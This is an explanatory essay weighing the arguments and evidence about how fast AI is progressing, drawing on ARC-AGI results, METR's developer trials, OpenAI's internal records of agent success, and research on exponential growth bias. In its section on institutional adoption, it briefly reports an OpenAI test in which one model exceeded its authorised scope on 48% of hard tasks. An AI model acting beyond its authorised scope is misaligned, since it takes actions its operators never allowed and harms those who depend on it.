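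### What is left of the generalisation argument

ARC Prize describes Astra's result as progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI. The ARC-AGI-3 games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike most situations in life. Astra may also have been familiar with this kind of game. In the six months between the launch of ARC-AGI-3 and the release of Astra, a laboratory could have used the 25 public games as a model for making thousands more to train on. ARC Prize did not report in its post on Astra whether OpenAI had done this.

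Astra's scores on other tests mostly did not rise, as they should have if it had become a much better learner in general. According to TNW, Astra scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at launch, the same as the model it replaced. It made up fewer answers on a test of knowledge but got worse at some other tasks. The index consists largely of knowledge, coding and professional tasks, so it may barely reflect skill at learning strange games. Still, these results are a reason not to read 99.9% as a measure of general ability.

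The best recent evidence for the sceptics comes from the Santa Fe Institute. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, asked whether a model that solves an ARC puzzle has understood the rule. They gave five models the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and, besides the usual test, asked each model to use the rule in five other ways:

- write a Python program that carries out the rule
- judge whether each of five new pairs of grids obeys it
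- invent a new pair that obeys it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid

The models passed all five tests on only 21–58% of tasks, 25 to 52 percentage points below their scores on the usual test. On 50 new puzzles the researchers made, the figure was 1–8%.

Part of this drop is arithmetic. A model that passes each of five independent tests 90% of the time will pass all five only 59% of the time. To allow for this, the researchers took 20 tasks that GPT-5.4 had passed and compared giving it five different tests with giving it one test five times. The different tests exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials and the repeated test in 20.2%. But when they left out the test of inventing a new pair, the figures were nearly equal, at 15.0% and 14.4%.

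A stronger result is that a model could state a rule correctly and then fail to follow it. When a model had written a correct program for the rule but got another test wrong, its wrong answer agreed with its own program only about a fifth of the time. A person who understood the rule might make slips too, but Beger and colleagues did not test people on the five uses, so nobody knows how often. The models predate Astra, and most ran at low reasoning effort. Running Astra on the 50 new puzzles would be a good test of whether the weakness remains.

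Chollet wrote in 2024 that he would consider AGI to have arrived once it became impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. That criterion doesn't give forecasters a date, and a single task that AI still fails would be enough to keep the question open. The speed at which models beat each test is more useful for forecasting. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years before o3 beat it, while ARC-AGI-3 lasted about six months.

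### A missing ingredient

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks predicting text is the wrong foundation for intelligence. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed systems that learn a model of the world, largely by watching it, and use that model to predict the results of their actions. Text gives a language model only a second-hand account of the physical world. If LeCun is right, language models should keep failing at planning and physical common sense however well they write.

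LeCun has also made a more mathematical argument in his talks. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, independently of the others. The probability that an answer of n tokens is still correct is then:

(1 − e)^n

If each token has a one in a thousand chance of making the answer wrong, an answer of 500 tokens is correct about 61% of the time, but an answer of 10,000 tokens is correct only about once in 22,000 attempts. By this argument, long chains of reasoning should almost always fail.

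Long chains of reasoning turned out to be the main source of progress. Chollet and colleagues describe an ARC puzzle on which Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 tokens of reasoning, although Gemini 3 Pro solved it with only 96. Under LeCun's formula, an answer of that length would have even a 50% chance of being correct only if the chance of error per token were about one in 200,000. More likely, models can recover from mistakes. Chollet and colleagues quote reasoning in which Claude Opus 4.5 found that its solution did not satisfy the puzzle and searched for another. Results have refuted this version of the argument because it assumes that errors are permanent.

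They have not refuted LeCun's broader claim. ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of rules, tracked where objects were and planned several moves ahead, which looks a lot like using an internal model of a world. LeCun could reply that a grid of coloured cells is nothing like a physical setting such as a kitchen. But his 2022 paper, which proposes a design for future systems, does not specify what result from a language model would show that the design is unnecessary. His supporters can therefore say that each success came in a domain that is still too simple.

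Since *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued that standard neural networks learn from examples without reliably acquiring rules that apply to every case. For example, a network trained to reverse lists may fail on lists unlike those in its training, whereas a person who understands how to reverse a list can reverse any list. Marcus wants to combine networks with explicit symbols and rules, like those in ordinary computer programs. He would expect networks alone to keep making elementary mistakes, and hybrids to do better.

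Case and Danger tried such a combination in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026). Their program, which contains no neural network, scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at a tiny fraction of a cent per task. Combined with the neural system that had won the 2025 contest with 24%, it reached 31.5% on the contest's leaderboard. This self-published result fits Marcus's view, but combining two systems that make different mistakes often helps even when neither uses symbols.

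Astra's results partly support both sides. When ARC Prize's testing partner let it run code, Astra wrote its own maze solver, then added programs for combat and for predicting the movements of guards. Marcus argued in 2025 that models that write and run code had vindicated his position, and he has a point, since an ordinary program does the exact rule-following. But the language model wrote the program, and Astra did not need code to score 99.9%. If language models needed access to a programming language, developers gave it to them years ago, so that need is no longer a reason to expect slow progress.

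Chollet has gone further than either of them, claiming that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing the industry to language models (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). Nobody can observe the research that would have happened otherwise, so no benchmark result can count for or against this claim. According to The Decoder, his laboratory, Ndea, is instead building a system that stores the useful ideas it discovers in a growing library and draws on them for later problems. Astra's home-made tools are a little like this library, but Astra built a new set for each game.

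### Learning after training

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that language models cannot improve on the job as people do. A new employee may be of little use for the first few months and very valuable after a year. But a developer fixes a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, when training ends. A user can then correct the model within a conversation, but the next conversation starts from the same place. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending them away and handing written notes on their mistakes to the next student. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar case on Patel's podcast that October.

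This argument has the clearest test of the five. If Patel is right, a model should be about as good at a particular job after six months as on the first day, unless its developer retrains it. A model that improved steadily with experience, as an employee does, would prove him wrong.

The ARC-AGI-3 results show that a model can learn a lot without changes to its weights. Astra started each game without being told the rules or the goal, but by the later levels it played more efficiently than people. Better memory was enough to produce most of the improvement. Developers can use the same approach in longer jobs by giving a model files for notes.

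But each game takes a person only minutes. ARC Prize did not test whether playing nine games made Astra better at the tenth, which would be closer to what Patel means. Notes also have limits, since much of what an experienced worker knows is hard to write down, as the saxophone comparison is meant to show.

A system can also adjust its own weights on the examples of a new task just before attempting it, a method called test-time training. Chollet and colleagues credit this method with the top scores in the ARC Prize contests of both 2024 and 2025. So far it has worked best on small, well-defined puzzles. A model that learned continually from thousands of users would also have to retain old skills and avoid absorbing users' mistakes.

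Some AI developers agree that the problem is unsolved. In April 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, listed continual learning and memory among the obstacles to AGI, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. By October he expected AGI in 2028 or 2029. He and Patel identify the same gap but disagree about how long it will take to close. Developers have so far answered part of the objection by improving models' memory, but nobody has yet shown a model that keeps getting better at a job over months.

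### Data, computing power and money

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), drew attention to how expensive progress by scaling is. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI had found that a language model's prediction error falls as a power of the computing used to train it:

error ∝ C^(−0.05)

Halving the error requires multiplying C by 2^(1/0.05), or 2^20, which is about a million. Each further halving requires another factor of a million. Companies can keep this up while their budgets grow quickly, but budgets cannot outgrow the economy for long. Data may also run out. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. If so, progress should slow or become much more expensive.

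When OpenAI gave o3 about 172 times as much computing power, its failure rate on ARC-AGI-1 roughly halved, from 24.3% to 12.5%. At the prices ARC Prize later used, a task cost $4,560 with the extra computing power and $26 without it, compared with about $5 for a person. Chollet and colleagues give a similar case from ARC-AGI-2, in which added software raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and its cost per task from $0.81 to $31.

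Other results go the opposite way. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 99.9% in a run that cost $18,817 and 62.7% in one that cost $26,098. The cheaper run kept the model's earlier reasoning, so the model did not have to repeat it. Even within the Standard harness, maximum reasoning effort cost about half as much as none, presumably because more reasoning led to fewer wasted moves. Chollet and colleagues also report that a network with only 7 million weights scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, while GPT-4o, which is many thousands of times larger, scored 5%.

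These findings are compatible, because Ord's curve describes what happens when developers do more of the same thing, and a new method starts a new curve. Chollet made this point when he wrote that no amount of extra computing would have got GPT-4 to o3's result. Since 2024, developers have moved to reasoning, better memory and more efficient designs as the returns from larger models shrank. Each of those may have diminishing returns of its own, and nobody can promise that another new method will follow.

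Developers have also found a partial way around the shortage of data. They have models generate and attempt problems, then train the models on the attempts that pass an automatic check. This works well for mathematics and programming, where a computer can often tell whether an answer is right. It works much less well for running a business or settling a dispute. Chollet and colleagues think the cost of assembling knowledge and building such checks for each field will determine which work AI automates next. If they are right, limited resources may make progress uneven between fields before they cause a general slowdown.

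Ord's argument applies when spending can no longer grow, so the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026 does not refute it. That progress does count against anyone who inferred that a slowdown would already have happened, as does the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rose faster after early 2024. A forecaster using Ord's argument would need to say when budgets will reach their limit and how much new methods will add before then.

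### Slow spread through institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different kind of doubt in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI will probably transform society, but they call it "normal" because they expect the change to happen over decades and under human control, as it did with electricity and the internet.

Their argument separates the invention of AI methods from the building of useful products, and both from adoption by people and organisations, because different things limit the speed of each stage. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but to make a reliable product, a company has to find out how the model fails in real use. They give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. An organisation that adopts a product then has to rearrange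 its work, as factory owners did when they replaced one central steam engine with many electric motors. In medicine, law or finance, where mistakes are serious, regulators and managers will move slowly on purpose.

So benchmark scores should rise much faster than productivity. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with forecasters who expect much faster change, and both sides agreed in it that most existing benchmarks would probably soon saturate. Astra's 99.9% is therefore consistent with their view.

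The best reply is that AI may spread faster than earlier technologies did. Factories needed new wiring and a new floor layout to use electric motors, but people can use language models on the computers and phones they already have. A model that can operate ordinary software can also take on work without anyone redesigning the job. And if established firms are slow to adopt AI, new firms organised around it can take their customers.

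Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people can have access to a tool without relying on it. Chollet and colleagues, who start from very different concerns, report that only about 7% of ChatGPT's free users had tried its "thinking" mode. They expected the technology of 2025 to take another five to ten years to spread, even within business.

Safety concerns also slow adoption, but this obstacle may shrink quickly. OpenAI tested whether models exceed their authorised scope on hard or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the public product's safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and few banks would give such a system access to their accounts. OpenAI reports 0% for Astra. A bank would want more evidence than one test that the seller designed, and gathering it takes time, which is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that adoption will be slow.

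Their thesis would be hard to defend if large firms handed consequential work to AI models within a year or two of the models becoming able to do it, and if productivity jumped as a result. They have also conceded that AI would stop being a normal technology if a strong form of AGI arrived and people deployed it soon.

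## What experiments and workplace records show

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies that a model can excel on a benchmark and still save its users little time. Since 2025, researchers have tested this by timing programmers with and without AI, and by counting how often AI agents finish the jobs people give them. An agent is a model that works through a job by itself, editing files and running programs.

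### Slower work that felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers chose 246 tasks from mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

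The random assignment makes the result informative. If developers chose when to use AI, they would use it on the jobs that suit it, and a comparison of times would partly reflect the differences between the jobs.

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their completion times by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut them by 20%. Their tasks actually took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI.

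So these developers did not learn from daily use that the tools were slowing them down. The trial gave sceptics good reason to distrust enthusiastic reports from users, and equally good reason to distrust a developer who says from experience that AI saves no time, because people seem to be poor at judging the effect either way.

The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so the true average could have been tiny. Because the developers knew their projects extremely well, an AI tool had less to add than it might for a newcomer. Becker and colleagues examined 21 factors that might have contributed to the slowdown, including the projects' size and quality standards.

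One participant described another limit in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*. The developer had held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, and large, open-ended ones that were hard to write up for the study. AI might have helped most with those tasks. The developer also thought it would be a mistake to still be citing the result three months later.

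### Why the follow-up is hard to interpret

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer.

| Trial | Developers | Change in completion time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
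| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimates moved towards a speed-up, but both newer intervals include zero. METR thinks the estimates are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study to avoid doing them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

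Suppose a developer has ten jobs that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts the time to nine hours on eight of them and to one hour on the other two, saving 26% of the developer's total time. If the developer keeps those last two jobs out of the study, the measured saving is only 10%, even if the other eight are randomly assigned to be done with or without AI.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to do tedious work by hand. One developer finished none of the tasks on which METR did not allow AI. Others ran agents in the background while doing something else, and had trouble saying how long a task had taken.

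An independent reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), starts from an overall speed-up of about 6% and finds a range of 5% to 25%, depending on the task and the developer. To test how much selection could matter, the author assumed large gains for the missing tasks and people, which gave a speed-up of about 20%. The author does not present this as a best guess, and it is still far below the speed-ups that some developers report for themselves.

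METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, though its data are only very weak evidence of how much more. The developers' reluctance to give up AI is also weak evidence that it helped them more, since the first group liked the tools even though they were slowing them down. The 19% slowdown was measured with models from early 2025, so it is a mistake to quote it as a fact about current AI.

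### More code than finished software

Saving time on a task is also different from producing more value. Some developers in METR's second trial said they chose different kinds of work when they had an agent, and others said the quality of the result changed. METR therefore asked separate questions about speed and the value of people's work in a survey published in May 2026. It warned that respondents have difficulty answering complex quantitative questions accurately.

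Records of output avoid that problem. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, in a study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

Some of this difference is what one would expect if writing code is only part of making software. Suppose it accounts for a third of the work behind a release, and AI makes that third 2.8 times as fast while the rest takes as long as before. The number of releases a team can produce in a given time then rises by a factor of:

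1 / (2/3 + (1/3)/2.8) = 1.27

A team would be writing code almost three times as fast and releasing 27% more software. The one-third share is an assumption, but the calculation shows how a programmer and a customer could form very different impressions of the same tools. The flat downloads are harder to explain this way. Perhaps people had little use for the additional software, or perhaps new programs take longer than the study period to gain users.

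### What OpenAI's records show

AI companies can observe their own researchers using models at work. OpenAI published *Research acceleration* on 6 September 2026 and an update on 18 November. For the September report, an AI classifier examined the tasks that OpenAI's researchers had given to coding agents. It judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have taken. OpenAI left out cases with uncertain outcomes.

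In October, agents working unaided completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to the November report. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied widely by kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the report.

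| Kind of work | Tasks agents completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Two of the lowest rates in the table are for programming, so the differences can't be explained simply by AI being good at programming and bad at everything else. A researcher who mostly builds training environments and a colleague who mostly monitors experiments could therefore disagree completely about how good the agents are, even if both described their own week accurately.

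OpenAI's researchers nevertheless value the agents highly. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 preferred the newest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model. When OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. The choices were hypothetical and the researchers' employer sells the product, but their answers are surprising because the tool fails at more than half of its two-to-four-hour tasks.

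The cost of checking may explain it. Suppose a researcher hands over a task that would take T hours, spends c hours on instructions and checking, and does the whole job by hand if the agent fails. With a success rate of p, the expected time is:

c + (1 − p) × T

This is less than T only if c is less than p × T. For a three-hour task and a success rate of 46%, the limit is about 83 minutes. A researcher who can check the work in half an hour saves 29% of the time on average. If checking takes an hour and a half, using the agent takes slightly longer on average than doing the task without it. Checking can be slow because, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes, work that looks finished may contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct.

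The same arithmetic may help explain the slowdown in METR's first trial (Becker et al.). The developers worked on mature projects with high standards, where checking someone else's code is slow, and they could do the job quickly themselves. Both factors make it harder for a tool to save time.

Agents can also be useful when they need human help. OpenAI reported in September that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. A researcher who corrects an agent once and then gets a day's work from it has still gained a lot. OpenAI also announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern" that could do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim covered only well-defined tasks under human direction, so it is compatible with a 35% rate of unaided success on much shorter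 tasks.

### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Naam used records like these to estimate time horizons of nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, both at 80% success. For comparison, he inferred newer models' benchmark horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where each five-point rise had gone with a doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. The inferred horizons were roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times his workplace estimate, and six hours for Google, 41 times his estimate. These longer horizons are extrapolations, so an error in the link between the index and METR's tasks would change the size of the gap.

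Naam adjusts OpenAI's figure upward to allow for faults in the agents' software tools and for ambiguous or impossible requests. If agents complete 46 of 100 tasks and ten of the others are impossible, their success rate on the possible ones is 46 out of 90, or 51%. Excluding such failures lengthens the estimated horizon. Naam says uncertainty about the adjustment does not change his overall conclusions much.

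OpenAI's two published success rates are enough for a rough check. METR's curve, odds of success = (h/t)^k, has two unknowns, and two points determine it. Taking 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale gives these results:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
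| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October estimate of 16 minutes matches Naam's number partly by luck, because his includes an upward adjustment and this one does not. The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the data, because it extends a curve fitted to tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If the October success rate for the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes. But a nine-hour horizon would require agents to succeed at most of the four-to-eight-hour tasks, and OpenAI reports that they fail at about two thirds of them. The gap is therefore real, though 33 is only a rough guess at its size.

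Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because performance at work is improving much more slowly than on METR's tests, where horizons have doubled every four months. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, so if horizons at work grew at the same rate, they would stay about 20 months behind the benchmark, and a forecaster could allow for the delay.

On the figures above, the answer depends on the success rate. The 50% horizon doubled in about five months, only a little slower than on METR's tests, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Agents became much better at long tasks they used to fail, but not much more dependable on short ones. Google released data for only one period, so we can't tell whether the same thing happened there.

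That pattern would support a complaint Gary Marcus made in May in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. Responding to METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview, he pointed out that a 50% success rate reveals little about reliability, and that there were no data for 95% or 99%. High reliability matters a lot to someone who depends on the work. If an agent has an 80% chance of getting each part of a five-part job right, it gets the whole job right only about a third of the time.

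### METR's November update

METR published results on 20 November 2026, the same day as Naam's essay. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of publicly available models on skills that matter for AI research. METR had added tasks that were more open-ended or would take people far longer than those in its earlier set.

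The length of tasks that AI can complete has continued to grow exponentially for tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The models did much worse when the task called for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and that its own researchers found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said the failures did not surprise him.

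Anyone who expected the trend to break once METR added harder tasks was wrong about tasks that can be checked automatically. But a forecaster who expects AI to take over research has to explain how skill at those tasks will turn into good judgement about what to study. Automatic checks can't supply that judgement, and it may take years to find out whether a new research direction was a good one.

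METR's headline figures are usually 50% horizons. If the working week is one too, it is about 18 times the two hours and 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's records. The gap that Naam found at 80% success would then also appear at 50%, though it would be smaller.

### Where the gap comes from

Much of the gap may come from whose time the researchers are counting. METR times skilled people who are new to the project. According to the estimate Naam cites, an expert in the field can be up to ten times as fast, so a task that counts as ten hours on METR's scale might take an OpenAI specialist one hour. Allowing for the full factor of ten would reduce Naam's gaps from 33 and 41 to about three and four, and the gap at 50% success to less than two. The correction could be smaller, because ten is the top of the range and some of OpenAI's estimates may already assume a person without special expertise.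 OpenAI describes them only as the time "a human" would take.

Another weakness is that OpenAI uses a classifier to estimate how long each task would take a person, whereas METR measures the times. If the classifier estimates ten minutes for a three-hour job and the agent fails, that counts as a failure on a short task. Such errors make success on short tasks look worse than it is, and the 80% horizon depends heavily on short tasks. Repeated errors of this kind could partly explain why the 80% horizon barely moved between March and October.

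Benchmark tasks also tend to be tidier than real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of the differences for its original tasks. They were marked automatically, none involved other agents, few required careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalized mistakes. Lee points out that at work one task often depends on another, the goal may change along the way, and people may disagree about whether someone has done the job well. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos avanzan al doble de velocidad que antes* (2026), the index behind METR's assessment of Anthropic also measures tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate real improvement.

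OpenAI's agents did worst on programs for running AI models, which are fairly easy to test, so tidiness can't be the whole explanation. Missing context is a more likely cause of the poor results on those programs. On METR's tests, the model and the person both start without knowledge of the project. Inside a company, the person may remember why a colleague wrote some code in a strange way, or which test always fails for no good reason. The agent often has only the files and a short request. Better records and longer memory could reduce this disadvantage even if the model's reasoning didn't improve.

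Unclear requests cause a related problem. A benchmark designer spends days making sure a task is complete and solvable, whereas a researcher may type one sentence and expect to add details later. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove failures caused by such requests, but it is hard to decide which failures to exclude. A good human assistant would sometimes have asked what the researcher meant, and in those cases the AI's failure to ask is also a shortcoming.

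OpenAI's records include only the work that researchers chose to give to agents. Researchers presumably keep back tasks they think an agent would fail at, so the published success rates probably overstate how much of a researcher's job agents can do. In METR's second trial, by contrast, developers withheld tasks on which AI would have helped most, so the trial probably understates the benefit of AI.

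Changes in what researchers delegate also affect the trend, and OpenAI warns that they may account for part of the improvement since March. Researchers may have learned which jobs agents do well and stopped assigning the others, which would raise the success rate even if the models stayed the same. Or they may have started assigning harder jobs of the same length, which would hide some of the models' progress. Giving each new model the same sample of March requests would separate these effects from the models' progress. Having specialists and newcomers do those requests by hand would show how much of Naam's gap comes from how people measure time.

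## Habits of judgement, incentives and exposure that can produce doubt

Some habits and experiences can lead people to doubt AI progress whether or not the doubt is correct. People may misjudge how fast a doubling quantity grows, distrust praise from anyone selling a product, or still judge AI by a chatbot they tried in 2023. Psychologists have studied a few of these tendencies carefully, but mostly not in relation to AI progress.

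### Exponential growth bias

In 1975, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a series of numbers that grew exponentially and asked them to predict a later one. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two thirds gave less than a tenth of it. Psychologists call this tendency to underestimate "exponential growth bias".

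Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, a 1977 follow-up, give an example. An index stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so five years later the index will be 22,026. In the 1975 experiment, people extended such series as if the yearly multiplier were much smaller:

actual multiplier = e^b

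multiplier people used = α × e^(βb)

Here b is the growth rate, which is 1 in the example, and α and β describe the person. Both would be 1 for someone who extrapolated perfectly. For most participants, β was about 0.2 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. If α is 1, a typical person reading the numbers would predict about 400, and one looking at the graph would predict about 180.

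Seeing more of an exponential series did not help people extrapolate it, according to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* describes an experiment with financial incentives in which participants greatly overestimated their own accuracy. In March 2020, researchers asked people to estimate coronavirus cases for each of the previous five days. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* reports that the average estimates rose in nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two.

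The same mistake would badly distort a forecast of time horizons. Suppose a model's horizon has risen from 30 minutes to an hour in four months. One forecaster expects it to keep doubling every four months, while another expects it to keep gaining 30 minutes over the same interval.

| Forecast | After 4 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every four months | 2 hours | 8 hours | 64 hours |
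| Gains 30 minutes every four months | 1.5 hours | 2.5 hours | 4 hours |

After four months the two forecasts are hard to tell apart, but after two years they differ by a factor of 16.

None of these experiments asked for forecasts about AI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that people may be failing to grasp AI's exponential growth, but this is an assertion. Technical people also have help that the participants lacked. Timmers and Wagenaar gave their students 30 seconds per problem and told them not to use formal mathematics. A forecaster can use a calculator or a logarithmic chart, on which exponential growth becomes a straight line. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, a study of 122 people during the pandemic, found that they underestimated growth much less on logarithmic charts. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth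 in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), 521 people extended straight-line trends accurately. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen in roughly a straight line, so this bias should hardly affect forecasts of it.

The wording of a growth rate also affects how well people understand it. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* describes a question about a country with 974 infections. Some people read that infections were growing by 9% a day, and others read that they were doubling every eight days. These rates are almost the same, and at either one the country reaches a million infections in about 80 days. Analytik News reports that people understood the growth better when researchers gave them doubling times, which is how METR already describes its trend. Falling numbers also help. When Timmers and Wagenaar showed people shrinking series, about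 a quarter extrapolated correctly. A forecaster could therefore look at the falling cost of a fixed task as well as the rising length of tasks.

Expecting growth to slow is not always a bias, because real exponential growth eventually ends. In February, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* and concluded that the inflection point, after which growth slows, had already passed. They offered this as evidence that exponential forecasts were fragile, not as a rigorous forecast of their own. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* treats doubts of this kind as "exponential blindness". METR's November results count against an inflection point that early, since task lengths were still growing exponentially. But Ge and colleagues had calculated their curve, so if they were wrong, the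 likely fault was in their choice of model. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks much like an exponential, so it is hard to estimate from that part when growth will slow.

### Redefining intelligence

Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, observed that once a machine solves a problem, people stop treating the solution as evidence of intelligence. Researchers call this the AI effect. For example, after IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics said it had relied on brute force. This habit could make progress look slower than it is, because people count the failures but not the successes.

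Santoro and Monin use the same name for a related effect, which they tested in experiments with about 5,000 people. According to Stanford GSB, the business school where Monin teaches, the main test had around 800 participants. Half read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and half read about trees. They then rated how essential each of 20 traits was to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to traits they thought AI lacked, such as personality and morality.

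Participants in Santoro and Monin's experiments did not give lower ratings to logic, language and other traits that people share with AI. The classic AI effect, in which people downgrade whatever machines can do, would seem to require lower ratings. The experiments also concerned what makes someone human, and Santoro and Monin ran them before ChatGPT made language models familiar. They are only indirect evidence about how people judge machine intelligence, and they did not test forecasts.

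Changing a definition can also be reasonable. People once thought that a machine would need abilities useful for many other tasks to play excellent chess. Deep Blue played excellent chess without them, so chess deserved less weight as a test of intelligence. Critics deserve more suspicion when they say in advance what success would prove and then deny it afterwards. Chollet replaced his puzzles after models solved them, but he kept his definition of intelligence.

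The AI effect is more likely to distort forecasts of AGI than forecasts of test scores, because people can always decide that AGI requires something more but cannot easily redefine whether a model scored above 80% by December.

### Old promises and new marketing

Many programmers have heard before that a new product would make them unnecessary. Some have also watched executives move from promoting cryptocurrency to promoting AI. Learning from this is sensible, because the failure rate of similar promises gives a base rate for judging new ones. But it is hard to decide which promises are similar. Someone who remembers only failed products will estimate a higher failure rate than someone who includes the internet and the smartphone.

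Dislike of marketing is harder to defend as a reason for doubt. If a company would announce a breakthrough whether or not it had one, the announcement is no evidence either way. But a reader irritated by the hype may take it as evidence that AI isn't progressing.

The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 shows how this might work. Lovely recalls in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, a Slovene translation of an MIT Technology Review article, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared the model to an expert with a doctorate in every subject. The launch then had technical faults, and OpenAI briefly withdrew its older models without warning. Many users thought GPT-5 was a step backwards, although it achieved the best results on benchmarks. On METR's tests, its 50% horizon was more than four times that of o1, released eight months earlier. Anyone who judged progress by how far the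 product fell short of Altman's promises would have thought progress had stalled when it was rapid. This account is plausible, but it would take an experiment to separate dislike of the marketing from disappointment with the product.

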